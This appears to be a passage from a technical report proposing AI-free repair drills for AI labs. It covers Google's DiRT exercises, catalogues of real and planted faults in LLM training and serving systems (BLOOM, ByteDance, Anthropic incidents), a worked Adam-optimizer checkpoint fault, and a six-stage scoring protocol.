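In another case, from Google's *Emergency Response*, engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find hidden dependencies. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company could no longer reach key systems. The engineers stopped the test and tried to reverse the change, but that failed because nobody had tested the reversal procedure. They then restored access to the backup copies by a method they had already tested, and asked key developers to correct the flaw in the software library.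 Everything was working again within an hour.

Although the plan had passed a thorough review, Google concluded that it had not understood how these systems interacted. The incident also shows why experts should remain on standby even if an exercise excludes them. The engineers had a tested method for restoring access, but they turned to the developers to correct the library. A laboratory running a drill without AI on a live system would also need a way to bring the AI back quickly.

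### How strong the evidence is

Most of these accounts come from people who ran the exercises or from their employers. The accounts describe embarrassing failures openly, which makes them more credible, but none compares teams that took part with similar teams that didn't. Google's systems and staff would probably have improved somewhat over those years without DiRT.

Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York in October 2012, was a rough test of how well the exercises had prepared Google. Krishnan told Network Computing that the company's technical infrastructure came through fine but that the storm revealed "a lot of gaps that we hadn't addressed at all." Most of the gaps concerned people. Some employees had flooded homes or no power, others lacked the information they needed to contact colleagues, and their problems overwhelmed the incident managers. In the next exercise, the organisers bombarded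 incident managers with similar requests, and the managers coped well. Six years of exercises had not prepared Google for some quite predictable effects of a storm, but it learned quickly from the experience.

An uneventful test can also be misleading. Google once tried to simulate the loss of data in its network, and nobody noticed. The organisers had picked a time of day with almost no traffic. Krishnan took the lack of reaction as a sign of resilience, but it may have been due as much to the timing.

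*AI in SRE*, a Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes the company as large enough to A/B test its reliability practices by comparing results with and without each one. The researchers found that showing on-call engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause of an incident reduced the average time to mitigate it by 10%. They report no such figure for drills. Google could run an equivalent trial of drills by assigning some teams to monthly exercises and comparing how quickly teams with and without them handled real incidents over the following year.

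It is also unclear how far Google's experience applies elsewhere. Deliberately breaking live systems remains uncommon, according to DZone, citing a 2026 report by the monitoring company LogicMonitor. Google has spare data centres and thousands of reliability engineers, while an AI laboratory may have only one training run of a given size and few people who know how it works.

### DiRT today

InfoQ's *Google Cloud Introduces Chaos Engineering Framework and Recipes for Distributed Systems* (2025) still describes DiRT as a yearly event that lasts several days. Nino (2026), in *Disaster Recovery Testing vs Chaos Engineering*, a set of slides by a Google engineer, divides the tests into three tiers:

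| Tier | What it tests | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | One system or product | A new release contains a bad configuration file that uses too much processing power and memory |
| 2 | A shared service and the systems that depend on it | A surge in traffic slows the service until it barely meets its promised standard |
| 1 | The whole organisation's response | Staff redeploy software with a known security hole and attack it |

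The configuration file in the lowest tier is much like the debugging setting that crashed Anthropic's training jobs. Nino also lists tests that bring up services with known bugs and tests that remove people who might have knowledge or experience. Combining the two would come very close to a repair drill, with a planted fault and no expert to ask. But the measures on the slides are how quickly service returns and how much data is lost, and a team could do well on both without understanding the bug.

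DiRT has also become more automated. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*, a chapter on Google's methods, explains that the company has fixed some risks so thoroughly that tests it once thought too dangerous to run are now automatic and "considered uninteresting." The systems have improved, but the results of those tests now have the same limits as Chaos Monkey's.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues go further, arguing that trying to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive" and that engineers should concentrate on setting limits for AI agents and judging their work. Google has already run an AI agent on thousands of incidents. It resolves minor ones by itself and, for critical operations, proposes repairs that a person must approve.

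This argument is reasonable when applied to routine incidents, particularly if AI multiplies the amount of new code, but it is weaker for unusual ones. When the agent can't identify a cause, it passes the incident to a person, so engineers will get the hardest cases and have fewer easy ones to learn from. Google also gives its staff a "Red Button" that can pause every action by AI agents during a catastrophic outage. The AI might still help with diagnosis after that, but people would have to carry out the repair, possibly for the first time in months.

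## Planting faults in AI training and serving systems

Google's exercises mostly took away power, networks or people. To test whether staff understand an AI system, a repair drill would need faults inside the software that trains and runs the models. Researchers already plant such faults, but to test tools and machines rather than staff. *FailBench* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) crashes chips on purpose to compare ways of recovering a training run. *torchtest2* (2026) hides silent faults in healthy models and records which checking tools detect them. An organiser could use the same techniques to test people, but choosing realistic faults that can't be cleared just by restarting something is harder.

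### What goes wrong in training runs

Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 used 16,384 chips for 54 days and was interrupted every 2.78 hours, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Faulty chips and memory caused most of the well over 400 interruptions. Six incidents involved silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong result without reporting an error. Google's Gemini runs had the same problem every week or two, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026).

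Wan and colleagues also published the record of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It covers 778,135 training jobs over three months.

| Incident | Count | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors from CUDA, the software that runs programs on Nvidia chips | 19,968 | 36% |
| Other errors with a clear signal, such as a full disk | 19,719 | 36% |
| Job hangs without an error | 5,506 | 10% |
| Job slows down | 442 | 0.8% |
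| Calculation produces an invalid number | 148 | 0.3% |
| Staff restart the job to change code or data | 9,582 | 17% |

This only covers incidents that somebody or something noticed, so many silent faults may be missing.

The same symptom can have different causes. In one month, ByteDance's largest jobs had 62 failures in which a program tried to access memory it wasn't allowed to use. Incorrect code or settings caused 41 of them, and infrastructure caused 21. Most of the hangs, 21 of 26, were due to infrastructure. Such symptoms are useful in a drill because engineers can't identify the cause from the symptom alone.

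However, ByteDance avoids diagnosis where it can. Its recovery software removes suspect machines, tries again, or reverts to an older version of the code. In 19 large jobs, these three responses resolved about 64% of failures. The software will remove a group of eight machines when only one or two are faulty, because leaving thousands of chips idle during an investigation would waste more computing capacity. This is a sensible way to run a cluster, but faults that any of these responses can fix are poorly suited to drills.

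*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has the best collection of silent faults, with 88 cases. The training program itself accounted for 32% of them, the frameworks it relies on for another 32%, and hardware for only 12%. Hardware caused most of Llama 3's interruptions, so an organiser who copied the mix of faults from a crash log would plant too many hardware faults. The study included only well-documented cases with a clear cause, so it probably leaves out some of the hardest ones.

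### Training faults to plant

Most of the software faults below are adapted from real errors that Jiang and colleagues reproduced. The gradient is the calculation that determines which way the software adjusts each weight, and how strongly.

| Part of the system | Planted fault and mechanism | Symptom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Every loading process starts from the same random seed, so they all fetch the same examples | Training looks normal, but the model sees less varied data |
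| Numerical precision | One calculation uses a number format with too narrow a range, so large values overflow | The measured error jumps, or invalid numbers appear |
| Checkpoint recovery | A restart restores the weights but not the optimizer's running averages | A jump after the restart, or almost nothing |
| Communication | The software limits large gradients on one chip but not on the others that hold the same layer | Copies of the layer drift apart while the error looks normal |
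| Communication | Chips begin an exchange with conflicting settings, so each waits for the others | The job hangs |
| Slow hardware | One chip runs at a lower clock speed | The whole job slows, because the other chips wait |
| Corrupting hardware | One chip returns zeros or altered values for some multiplications | Often nothing; sometimes a spike in the error |
| Evaluation code | Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the model during training, stays on during tests | Scores change from run to run |

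The drifting layers come from BLOOM, a language model that Hugging Face and others trained in 2022 on 384 chips for three and a half months. The software split most layers across several chips but kept full copies of some small ones. A bug in the optimizer limited large gradients on only the first chip, so the copies gradually diverged. Nothing crashed, and the training error looked normal. The team found the problem after ten days while investigating something else. Otherwise, it would have found it when merging the copies into one finished model. The repair took another nine days.

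Jiang and colleagues planted the same fault in a small model. After 2,000 steps, merging the copies made the test error 2.7% higher than it should have been, and after 4,000 steps, 4.7% higher. An engineer looking at that model would see only a slightly disappointing result.

Their own tool, TrainCheck, learns rules from healthy training programs, such as "these copies should stay identical", and checks that new runs obey them. It caught 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step, while methods that tracked measures such as the model's error caught only two. It identified the exact cause in ten of the 18 cases. TrainCheck isn't a language model, so a drill that bans AI help could still allow it. But if it points to the faulty line, the engineers won't have much left to work out.

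ByteDance once traced a hardware slowdown to one of its own diagnostic programs, which had removed a setting that kept the chips at a fixed speed. Hardware faults that corrupt data are harder to trace because they may come and go. In one case, ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines responsible, and the Nvidia diagnostic program it uses catches only 70% of such faults.

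Faults in evaluation code belong in the catalogue because they make a good model look bad. Engineers who trust the scores may spend days looking for a defect in the training system, or "repair" something that wasn't broken. A drill could include such a fault to test whether anyone questions the measurement.

### Serving faults to plant

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified 156 serious incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. About 60% arose in the inference engine, the program that loads a model and generates its answers, mostly because requests took too long or the engine ran out of resources. Another 16% came from model configuration. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of 705 failures that users of open models reported, also finds the main difficulty in configuration, deployment and the surrounding software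 rather than in the models.

In 48% of Microsoft's incidents, staff took no action or only watched, often because the problem went away. In 28% they had to change code or settings, and those 44 cases are probably the best source of drill material. But the record contains few silent faults. Only about five incidents involved invalid output from a wrong setting, and about five more involved the cache where the engine keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed.

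The first three faults below are based on incidents at Anthropic. The last is invented, but Microsoft's categories include invalid weights. A token is a piece of text, such as a word or part of one.

| Part of the system | Planted fault and mechanism | Symptom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request routing | 1% of requests go to servers set up for much longer inputs, and each user stays on the same server | A few users get persistently worse answers, but the average barely changes |
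| Memory cache | The software clears a conversation's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once after a long break | The model seems forgetful and repeats itself |
| Token sampling | A fast, approximate search for the likeliest next tokens sometimes misses the best one | Odd words appear in otherwise normal answers |
| Mismatched weights | One of many copies of the model loads a layer from an older checkpoint | Answers get worse only when a request reaches that copy |

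### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of silent faults in a live serving system. On 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests began going to the wrong servers, ones meant for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives the same peak figure. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

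Meanwhile, two other faults had begun. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters showed up in English answers. The other fault affected token sampling. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chips, converted some operations to 32-bit. Two operations could then give different results for which token was most likely, and sampling sometimes dropped the best candidate.

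Engineers had seen a version of this in December 2024 and added a workaround. They removed it the following August, believing they had fixed the cause, but it had been hiding a deeper fault in the approximate search, which could return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. During those eight months, the workaround would have passed any test that checked only for the symptom.

The sampling fault was very hard to investigate because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran nearby or whether a debugging tool was on. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had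 identified the causes, more than five weeks after the first fault appeared. It eventually replaced the approximate search with an exact one, accepting a small loss of speed.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that together looked like a general decline in quality. One was meant to clear old reasoning once from conversations that had been idle for an hour, but it cleared the reasoning on every later turn. The mistake got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers took over a week to confirm the cause. Anthropic later had two of its models review the code. Opus 4.7 found the mistake when it had the necessary code repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not.

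These cases support Hochstein's complaint that experiments usually inject one fault at a time. A drill with only the routing fault would be much easier than the situation Anthropic's engineers faced. An organiser could plant two or three faults together, but would then find it harder to tell what knowledge the team lacked.

### A worked example: Adam's missing averages

Some faults are simple enough to calculate. Adam is the optimizer, or method of turning gradients into weight changes, behind many large language models. For each weight it keeps two running averages, *m* for the gradient and *v* for the gradient squared. At step *t*, with gradient *g*, it updates them as follows:

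mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

The settings β₁ and β₂ determine how slowly each average forgets. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam scales them up before it changes the weight *w*:

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − α m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

α is the learning rate, which sets the overall step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Late in a run, β₁ᵗ and β₂ᵗ are practically zero, so the correction has almost no effect.

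Suppose a run crashes after 100,000 steps. The planted fault makes the software restore the weights and the step counter but set both averages to zero. Adam now has empty averages, as it would at the start of training, but the counter is at 100,000 and so it doesn't correct for them. If the gradient stays constant, a normal step has size α. On the *k*th step after the restart, the step is larger or smaller than normal by this factor:

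(1 − β₁ᵏ) / √(1 − β₂ᵏ)

Altenbernd and colleagues use β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, which they describe as common practice. With these values, the first step after the fault is 0.1 / √0.001, or about 3.2 times its normal size. The steps keep growing for a while because the average in the numerator recovers within a few dozen steps, while the one in the denominator takes thousands. The same fault has very little effect on some large language models, which use β₂ = 0.95 instead.

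| Steps after the restart | Size relative to normal, β₂ = 0.999 | Size relative to normal, β₂ = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 5.80 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 6.57 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 6.24 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

With β₂ = 0.999, the extra movement eventually totals roughly 1,200 normal steps. With β₂ = 0.95, the steps start at less than half their normal size, peak at about 1.1 times normal and settle within 100 steps, so an engineer watching the error would probably notice nothing wrong.

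Real gradients vary, which makes the fault somewhat easier to notice. The opposite extreme from a constant gradient is one that keeps its size but changes sign at random. Its positive and negative values mostly cancel in *m*, so a typical normal step is only about 0.23α. The first step after the restart is still 3.2α, about 14 times normal. With β₂ = 0.95, the first step is about twice normal. Real training falls between the two extremes. Limiting large gradients, a common precaution, wouldn't help, because the size of the gradient cancels out when Adam divides one average by the other.

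In a drill, the team would see the error jump just after a restart and might suspect a damaged checkpoint, bad data or a new machine. Loading the same checkpoint again would repeat the jump. Lowering the learning rate would make the jump smaller but leave the fault in place. Resetting Adam's step counter to zero would remove most of the jump, since Adam would then correct for the empty averages, but it could restart the learning-rate schedule if that uses the same counter. The proper repair is to make the software load the saved averages and then rerun training from the checkpoint, because the oversized steps have already changed the weights.

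If an engineer can explain why resetting the counter helps, they understand what the correction is for. This fault is invented, but Jiang and colleagues list similar real ones, including a function that failed to save some of a model's weights.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Software researchers often use artificial faults to judge how good a set of tests is, so they have studied for years whether those faults are a good substitute for real ones. Just and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, found that tests which catch more artificial faults also tend to catch more real ones, although some real faults had no artificial counterpart. The results of Natella and colleagues (2013), in *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, were less encouraging, because many of the faults they injected were so obvious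 that ordinary tests would have caught them before release. Both studies looked at tests and programs, so they don't show that people who can repair artificial faults can also repair real ones.

There is less evidence for machine-learning code. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that nobody had previously compared artificial and real faults in such code systematically. Researchers use artificial faults mainly because real ones are scarce and hard to reproduce. An artificial fault is usually one small change, while a real one may combine several.

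Artificial faults seem to be more useful when they imitate real mistakes. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) uses DeepCrime, a tool that alters a program or its data before training in ways modelled on errors developers have made. Other tools alter the finished model in ways not based on real errors. But the researchers filtered DeepCrime's faults, and for one group of models kept only those that raised the average error to between 1.5 and 5 times its original level. BLOOM's fault raised the error by less than 5% in the small reproduction, so a similar filter would have excluded it. A drill that used the same filter would test people only on faults that are very easy to notice.

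Imitating a chip that corrupts data is also difficult. The usual method is to flip one of the bits (zeros and ones) that make up a number, but simulated defects mostly produce other errors. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre chip for over three million hours of simulator time. About half of the corrupted values were zero, and single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the rest. Only 1% of corrupted values were infinite or invalid numbers, which monitoring software often looks for.

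Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in the multiplications of small language models during training. Flips in most positions had little effect on the final error, though the weights always ended up different from those of a healthy run. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, did measurable harm. In Tung and colleagues' simulations, defects affected the exponent less often than the other digits. Many real bit flips may therefore do no visible damage, but Altenbernd and colleagues didn't test the zeros that were common in the simulations.

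Engineers can train on faulty machines instead of simulating faults. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service. Most of the errors were small, but some runs had sudden spikes in training loss or ended with different weights than on healthy machines. A laboratory could keep a few faulty chips for drills, although it couldn't control when they produced errors.

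Time is another difficulty. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) warns that simplified bit flips and short runs can miss problems that appear only late in training. A drill that lasts an afternoon can miss them too. Organizers could instead train a small model with the fault for several weeks beforehand, then give the team the logs and checkpoints.

### Replaying incidents or inventing faults

Replaying a past incident gives the organiser a realistic fault and a record of its symptoms and fix. However, staff may remember the answer or find it in the postmortem, and the code may have changed so much that the old fault no longer fits. Solved incidents are also a biased sample because they exclude faults that nobody found.

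An invented fault is new to everyone and can target a particular piece of knowledge, as the Adam example does. But organisers can only invent faults they understand, and they may choose ones that suit their own expertise or are too easy. Natella and colleagues' result suggests a simple check, which is to run the laboratory's existing tests and monitors on each planted fault and discard any they detect, since people could find those by reading an alert.

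The most promising approach is probably to reproduce the mechanism of a real incident in a different part of the system. BLOOM's optimizer treated copies of a layer differently on different chips. An organiser could create the same kind of mismatch in another calculation, so that an engineer who had read about BLOOM would still have to find it. Anthropic's workaround could be the basis for a drill in which the team inherits an old patch and has to decide whether it is safe to remove.

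### A small copy or the live system

Planting a silent fault in a live training run could spoil a very expensive model, and planting one in a live serving system would give real users worse answers. The obvious place to plant either fault is a separate copy of the system. Tools for planting faults exist, and *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes one that reads a configuration file and can place a fault at any point in a language model while it generates text.

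Some faults can be reproduced on a small copy of the system. The Adam calculation is the same on one chip as on 10,000, and Jiang and colleagues reproduced BLOOM's fault on a small scale. Aljbab and Barrak ran their crash tests on eight chips. They say that broad results, such as which designs stop completely when one chip fails, should carry over to larger systems, but that exact overheads may not. Some failures appear only at the largest scale.

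When a training job is scaled down for testing, its layout matters as much as its size. To find machines that corrupt results, ByteDance runs a smaller version of the job that divides the model among chips in the same way but trains fewer copies of the model in parallel. Ordinary stress tests may miss these faults because they don't reproduce the communication patterns of the real job. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered from 0, and machine 13 is faulty. The software first divides the machines into six groups of four and runs the smaller job on each. The group with machines 12 to 15 gives bad results. The software then regroups the machines so that 1, 7, 13 and 19 are together, and that group gives bad results too. Machine 13 is the only one in both groups, which identifies it as the faulty machine.

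Small differences between a copy and the live system can also hide a fault. In Anthropic's 2026 case, an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the mistake in most sessions. An organiser therefore has to confirm that a planted fault produces its symptom in the copy before giving it to a team.

That requires knowing how much healthy runs normally vary. *TrainSDC* (2026) repeated training runs without faults to measure how much the results differed, then injected faults. A drill needs the same baseline. With β₂ = 0.95, the effect of Adam's missing averages might be smaller than the difference between two healthy runs, and the team could then find the fault only by reading the code or inspecting the averages.

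## Running and scoring a repair drill without AI help

A planted fault tests people only if rules set what they may use and what earns credit. The protocol below is a proposed design, not an established practice. It draws on game days, research on troubleshooting and engineers' accounts of real incidents. A team that restores the system without finding the cause earns less than half of the points.

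### The protocol

Suppose a laboratory chooses the checkpoint fault, in which a restart sets Adam's running averages to zero. The drill could go like this:

1. The organiser makes an isolated copy of the training system, with its own chips, data and logs.
2. The organiser runs the copy several times without a fault and records how much its speed and training error normally vary.
3. The organiser plants the fault, confirms that the error jumps as expected, and tells only the proctor.
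4. The laboratory cuts off the team's access to AI assistants.
5. The team takes over the copy as if starting an ordinary shift. The proctor starts the clock without saying whether anything is wrong.
6. The proctor logs every check and every change, with the time.
7. After eight hours at most, each engineer writes an explanation alone, and then everyone discusses what happened.
8. The organiser removes the fault, confirms that the copy behaves normally again and files a bug report for any real defect the team came across.

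Whoever wrote the checkpoint code should not be on the team, just as Google keeps its experts out of DiRT. Someone should follow up on the bug reports because, according to *Weathering the Unexpected*, tests have almost no value if nobody fixes the problems they expose.

Isolated copies are already common in tests of AI. *From Chaos to Confidence* (Arora and Bhavya, 2025) describes more than 50 failure scenarios built in isolated systems to test AI assistants. People could attempt the same kind of scenario.

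The organiser of a drill has to hide the fault carefully. In *Measuring Troubleshooting Skills Using Hardware-Free Simulation*, Mallory and Elliott (1978) tested US Air Force technicians on broken electronic instruments and tried to design faults that nobody could find just by looking. In software, a recently changed file can reveal the fault, as a burnt component would in hardware. *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, by Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie, describes a hand-built tracker of big changes across the company, which his team checks for anything that happened around the start of an incident. A planted change would stand out there unless the organiser surrounded it with harmless ones.

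The copy can also make the drill too easy. Mallory and Elliott warn that every check took the same effort in paper simulations, whereas technicians working on real equipment have to decide whether a difficult check is worth doing. A small copy of a training system has the same problem. If a restart takes one minute instead of 30, the team can try 20 settings in the time it would otherwise spend thinking about one. The organiser could compensate by limiting each team to ten restarts.

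Cutting off AI means disabling assistants that can join a discussion on their own, as well as closing chat windows. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed describes a company assistant that joined an incident discussion uninvited to report that two people were away from their keyboards and would be back soon. That message was useless, but an assistant like that could just as easily post the answer. A workable rule is to allow anything that would still function if every AI model were switched off, such as ordinary search tools and existing documentation.

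The organiser must also decide when to withdraw the AI. According to InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026), one risk of automation is that people join an incident only after AI has done much of the early investigation, and so lack context. Some drills could therefore begin with an AI assistant and remove it after 20 minutes, leaving the team with half-finished notes that may be wrong.

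### Why restored service is a poor score

Engineers can end many failures without diagnosing them by restarting the system, rolling back to an earlier version or swapping a part, as ByteDance often does. Palcuie recommends rolling back when that is easy. But he asks what an engineer has learned if Claude finds the error and suggests a rollback, the engineer approves it, and it works.

A quick fix can reinforce a wrong explanation. If Claude's serving system loses its memory cache, the servers have to process many prompts again, so the number of requests on Palcuie's graphs roughly doubles when the errors appear. Whenever he shows Claude such a graph, it diagnoses a shortage of capacity and recommends more servers. He has corrected it six or seven times and thinks a new colleague would be persuaded immediately. Extra servers might well absorb the load, and a team scored only on restored service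 would then get full marks even though it had misunderstood the problem.

Speed isn't a reliable guide to understanding. Engineers who used AI did worse on Anthropic's quiz but finished the task only slightly faster than the others, and Scientific American reports that the difference in time was not statistically significant.

Mallory and Elliott point out that a plain pass or fail also doesn't show why people failed, which tasks were too hard for them or what training they need.

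### Six stages

Mallory and Elliott break troubleshooting into steps, from noticing a symptom to working out which component could have caused it. They also recorded the order of each technician's checks. Palcuie separates detecting an incident, responding to it and preventing another. Combining the two gives six stages. A team could earn two points for completing a stage unaided, one for completing it partly or with a hint, and none otherwise.

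| Stage | What earns two points | Example for the checkpoint fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Reporting the failure without a prompt | The error jumped after the restart by more than it normally varies |
| Locating | Identifying the faulty part | The code that loads Adam's averages |
| Explaining | Describing the mechanism and correctly predicting a consequence | Adam has empty averages but doesn't correct for them, so resetting its step counter would remove most of the jump |
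| Repairing | Removing the fault and the damage it did | Load the saved averages and rerun training from the checkpoint |
| Checking | Showing that the repair works and breaks nothing else | Restart twice and compare the results with healthy runs |
| Preventing | Adding a safeguard against similar faults | A test that saves and reloads a checkpoint, then compares every stored value |

Locating a fault and explaining it need separate scores because a team can find a fault without understanding it. Suppose there have been 64 code changes since the last healthy version. The engineers can test the version halfway through to see which half contains the fault, then repeat the process on that half. Six tests will identify the faulty change, even if the engineers don't know what the code does. Mallory and Elliott used the same halving method to work out the fewest checks needed to find each fault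 in a circuit, which is three for a row of eight components. With a full log, an organiser can measure how well a team searches by comparing the number of checks it made with this minimum.

Reed gives a good example of why checking needs its own score. During an incident, a team needed to copy a feature from a service written in Java to one written in Go. The team knew very little Go, so it used AI. The new code had no tests, the engineers found it hard to review, and it caused a second incident. Reed thinks this made the episode two to three times as long, though he admits he can't prove it.

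Palcuie says that companies value prevention most in senior engineers, and that these engineers earn promotion by making a whole class of incidents impossible. Prevention is also the stage a drill is most likely to skip, because by then everyone is tired and the system is working again.

The log should record when the team completes each stage, as well as the total time. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* compares the 28 minutes an on-call engineer spent on one incident with the 8 minutes its AI product took. This is a single case from a company that sells the product. But according to the account, the engineer spent most of the time deciding whether the team's own release had triggered the alerts, which the total would not show.

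### Runs with no fault, predictions and hints

The organiser should plant no fault in perhaps three drills out of ten. If people know that there is always a fault, they will keep looking until they find something odd, and they get little credit for noticing it. A team that reports a fault in all ten drills will catch all seven planted faults, but it will also raise three false alarms and may "repair" three healthy systems. In a drill with no fault, the team earns full marks by concluding that the system is normal and giving the evidence.

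The engineers should also write down what they expect each change to do before they make it. Someone who blames a damaged checkpoint would predict that loading an older one will remove the jump. It won't, because the fault affects every restart. Lowering the learning rate will make the jump smaller, so an engineer who tries it could easily claim success. A written prediction shows whether the engineer expected a cure or only a smaller jump. If a team's repair works after several wrong predictions, luck probably played a part.

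Each engineer should write a separate prediction, as in a chaos experiment, especially since the response to a serious incident becomes a team effort within minutes, as Great Circle notes. Writing takes time and may help people think more clearly than they would in a real outage. But the demand is not so unusual, since Palcuie wants on-call engineers to write out their debugging steps in a shared channel.

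Hints are for teams that get stuck. Mallory and Elliott's technicians missed two problems out of three on average, even though about half of them were instructors. A team that never locates the fault has no chance to show whether it could have explained or repaired it. The organiser can therefore write a fixed list of hints in advance and give the team one for every full hour it spends without locating the fault:

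1. The data and the chips are healthy.
2. The failure occurs only after a restart.
3. Compare what is in the checkpoint with what the software holds in memory after loading it.
4. Both of Adam's averages are zero after loading.

A team that needs the last hint gets no points for locating the fault but can still earn points for the later stages. Letting the proctor improvise, as the game master does in Google's Wheel of Misfortune, is a good way to teach, but it makes results hard to compare because one team may get more help than another.

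### Two imaginary teams

Suppose two teams face the checkpoint fault, which arrived with this week's software release. Both see the error jump after a restart.

The fast team reinstalls last week's software and restarts from the same checkpoint. Training is back to normal in ten minutes. The engineers watch the error briefly, then stop. They know the new release caused the problem but not why, and they don't ask whether other runs have restarted with it.

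The slow team needs two hints and two and a half hours to locate the fault. By the end of the fifth hour, they have explained the missing averages, corrected the code, rerun the damaged steps and compared several restarts with healthy runs. They also add a test, but it covers only the averages and would miss other data that the software failed to restore.

| Measure | Fast team | Slow team |
| --- | --- | --- |
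| Noticing | 2 | 2 |
| Locating | 1 | 1 |
| Explaining | 0 | 2 |
| Repairing | 1 | 2 |
| Checking | 1 | 2 |
| Preventing | 0 | 1 |
| Total out of 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Time until training is normal | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

The fast team finishes in one-thirtieth of the time, but the slow team scores twice as many points. A laboratory could try to combine the two measures by deducting points for each hour, but the winner would depend on the size of the deduction. The slow team wins 7.5 to 4.9 at half a point per hour and loses 4.7 to 0 at two points per hour. The ranking changes at just over one point per hour, and there is no obvious reason to choose a deduction above that rather than below it.

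It would be better to report the time and the six scores separately. The fast team did what a laboratory would want in a live emergency. If 10,000 chips had been waiting, its response would have wasted about 1,700 chip-hours, compared with 50,000 for the slow team. But the fast team's result is almost no evidence that its engineers understand how the training software works.

The ideal response is to roll back first and investigate afterwards, and a drill should reward people for doing both. When a team restores training, the proctor can record the time, then give the team a copy that still has the faulty release and ask what is wrong with it. A team that restored training quickly might also be able to identify the fault. Alternatively, the organiser could plant the fault in every version the team can reinstall, which forces the team to diagnose it because a rollback doesn't help. However,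 the drill then no longer tests whether people would think to roll back first.

### Used-up faults, AI-written monitoring and training to the test

After the debrief, a team knows the fault, and other teams may soon hear about it. If every drill needs a new fault, a laboratory with 50 faults and four teams that each do one drill a month will run out of new ones in just over a year. Giving all four teams the same fault each month makes the collection last more than four years and makes the results easier to compare. The teams should then do the drill on the same day, or those that finish early should keep the fault secret until the last team has finished. The organiser should publish the lessons as soon as secrecy is no longer necessary, so that others can learn from them.

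An organiser can easily exclude live AI help from a drill, but alarms and dashboards that an AI wrote months ago will keep working and can give the answer away. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an example of live help. One evening, an engineer learned that roughly 44 tests on a new service weren't running. He asked Claude, which found that they had disappeared when a setting was turned on that morning. Previously, he would have begun an hour-long investigation.

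Whether to leave AI-written alarms on depends on which emergency the drill represents. If the laboratory's models are down, the alarms would still be available, so the team should have them. If the staff have stopped trusting AI-written code, the organiser should turn the alarms off because they are suspect too. When an alarm names the faulty part, the team should get no points for locating it but can still earn the points for explaining it.

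Teams may also learn to do well in the drills without getting better at repairs. After three checkpoint faults in a row, everyone will look at the checkpoints first. The organiser can choose at random which part of the system to break, and score new kinds of fault separately. If a team improves only on familiar kinds, it has mostly learned which faults the organiser tends to plant.

People will be more tempted to train to the test if managers use the scores in performance reviews. *Weathering the Unexpected* advises organisations to focus on fixing the error instead of reprimanding people for it. That is good advice here too, since engineers who fear a low score might not write down honest predictions.

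### Who already works without AI

The closest real cases involve either incident practice or time without AI, but rarely both. The campaign No AI Fridays asks software teams to turn off their AI assistants one day a week, write code by hand and read the documentation. The aim is to keep skills from fading and to let people examine choices the AI made for them. Teams may still use AI tools to review handwritten code. Its website lists one participant, the web-programming project htmx, and gives no results. A day of ordinary coding doesn't require anyone to find a fault under time pressure.

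Existing practice incidents often involve AI. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, describes simulations by his employer, Rootly, and Uptime Labs. Engineers manage an outage at an imaginary online shop while language models play colleagues such as the chief executive. Kalache doesn't say that participants have to work without AI assistants. In an earlier job at a software engineering school, he gave students broken infrastructure to diagnose and repair, after Dropbox told him that the graduates it hired had too little experience of troubleshooting. Those exercises were much like repair drills, but he reports no scores.

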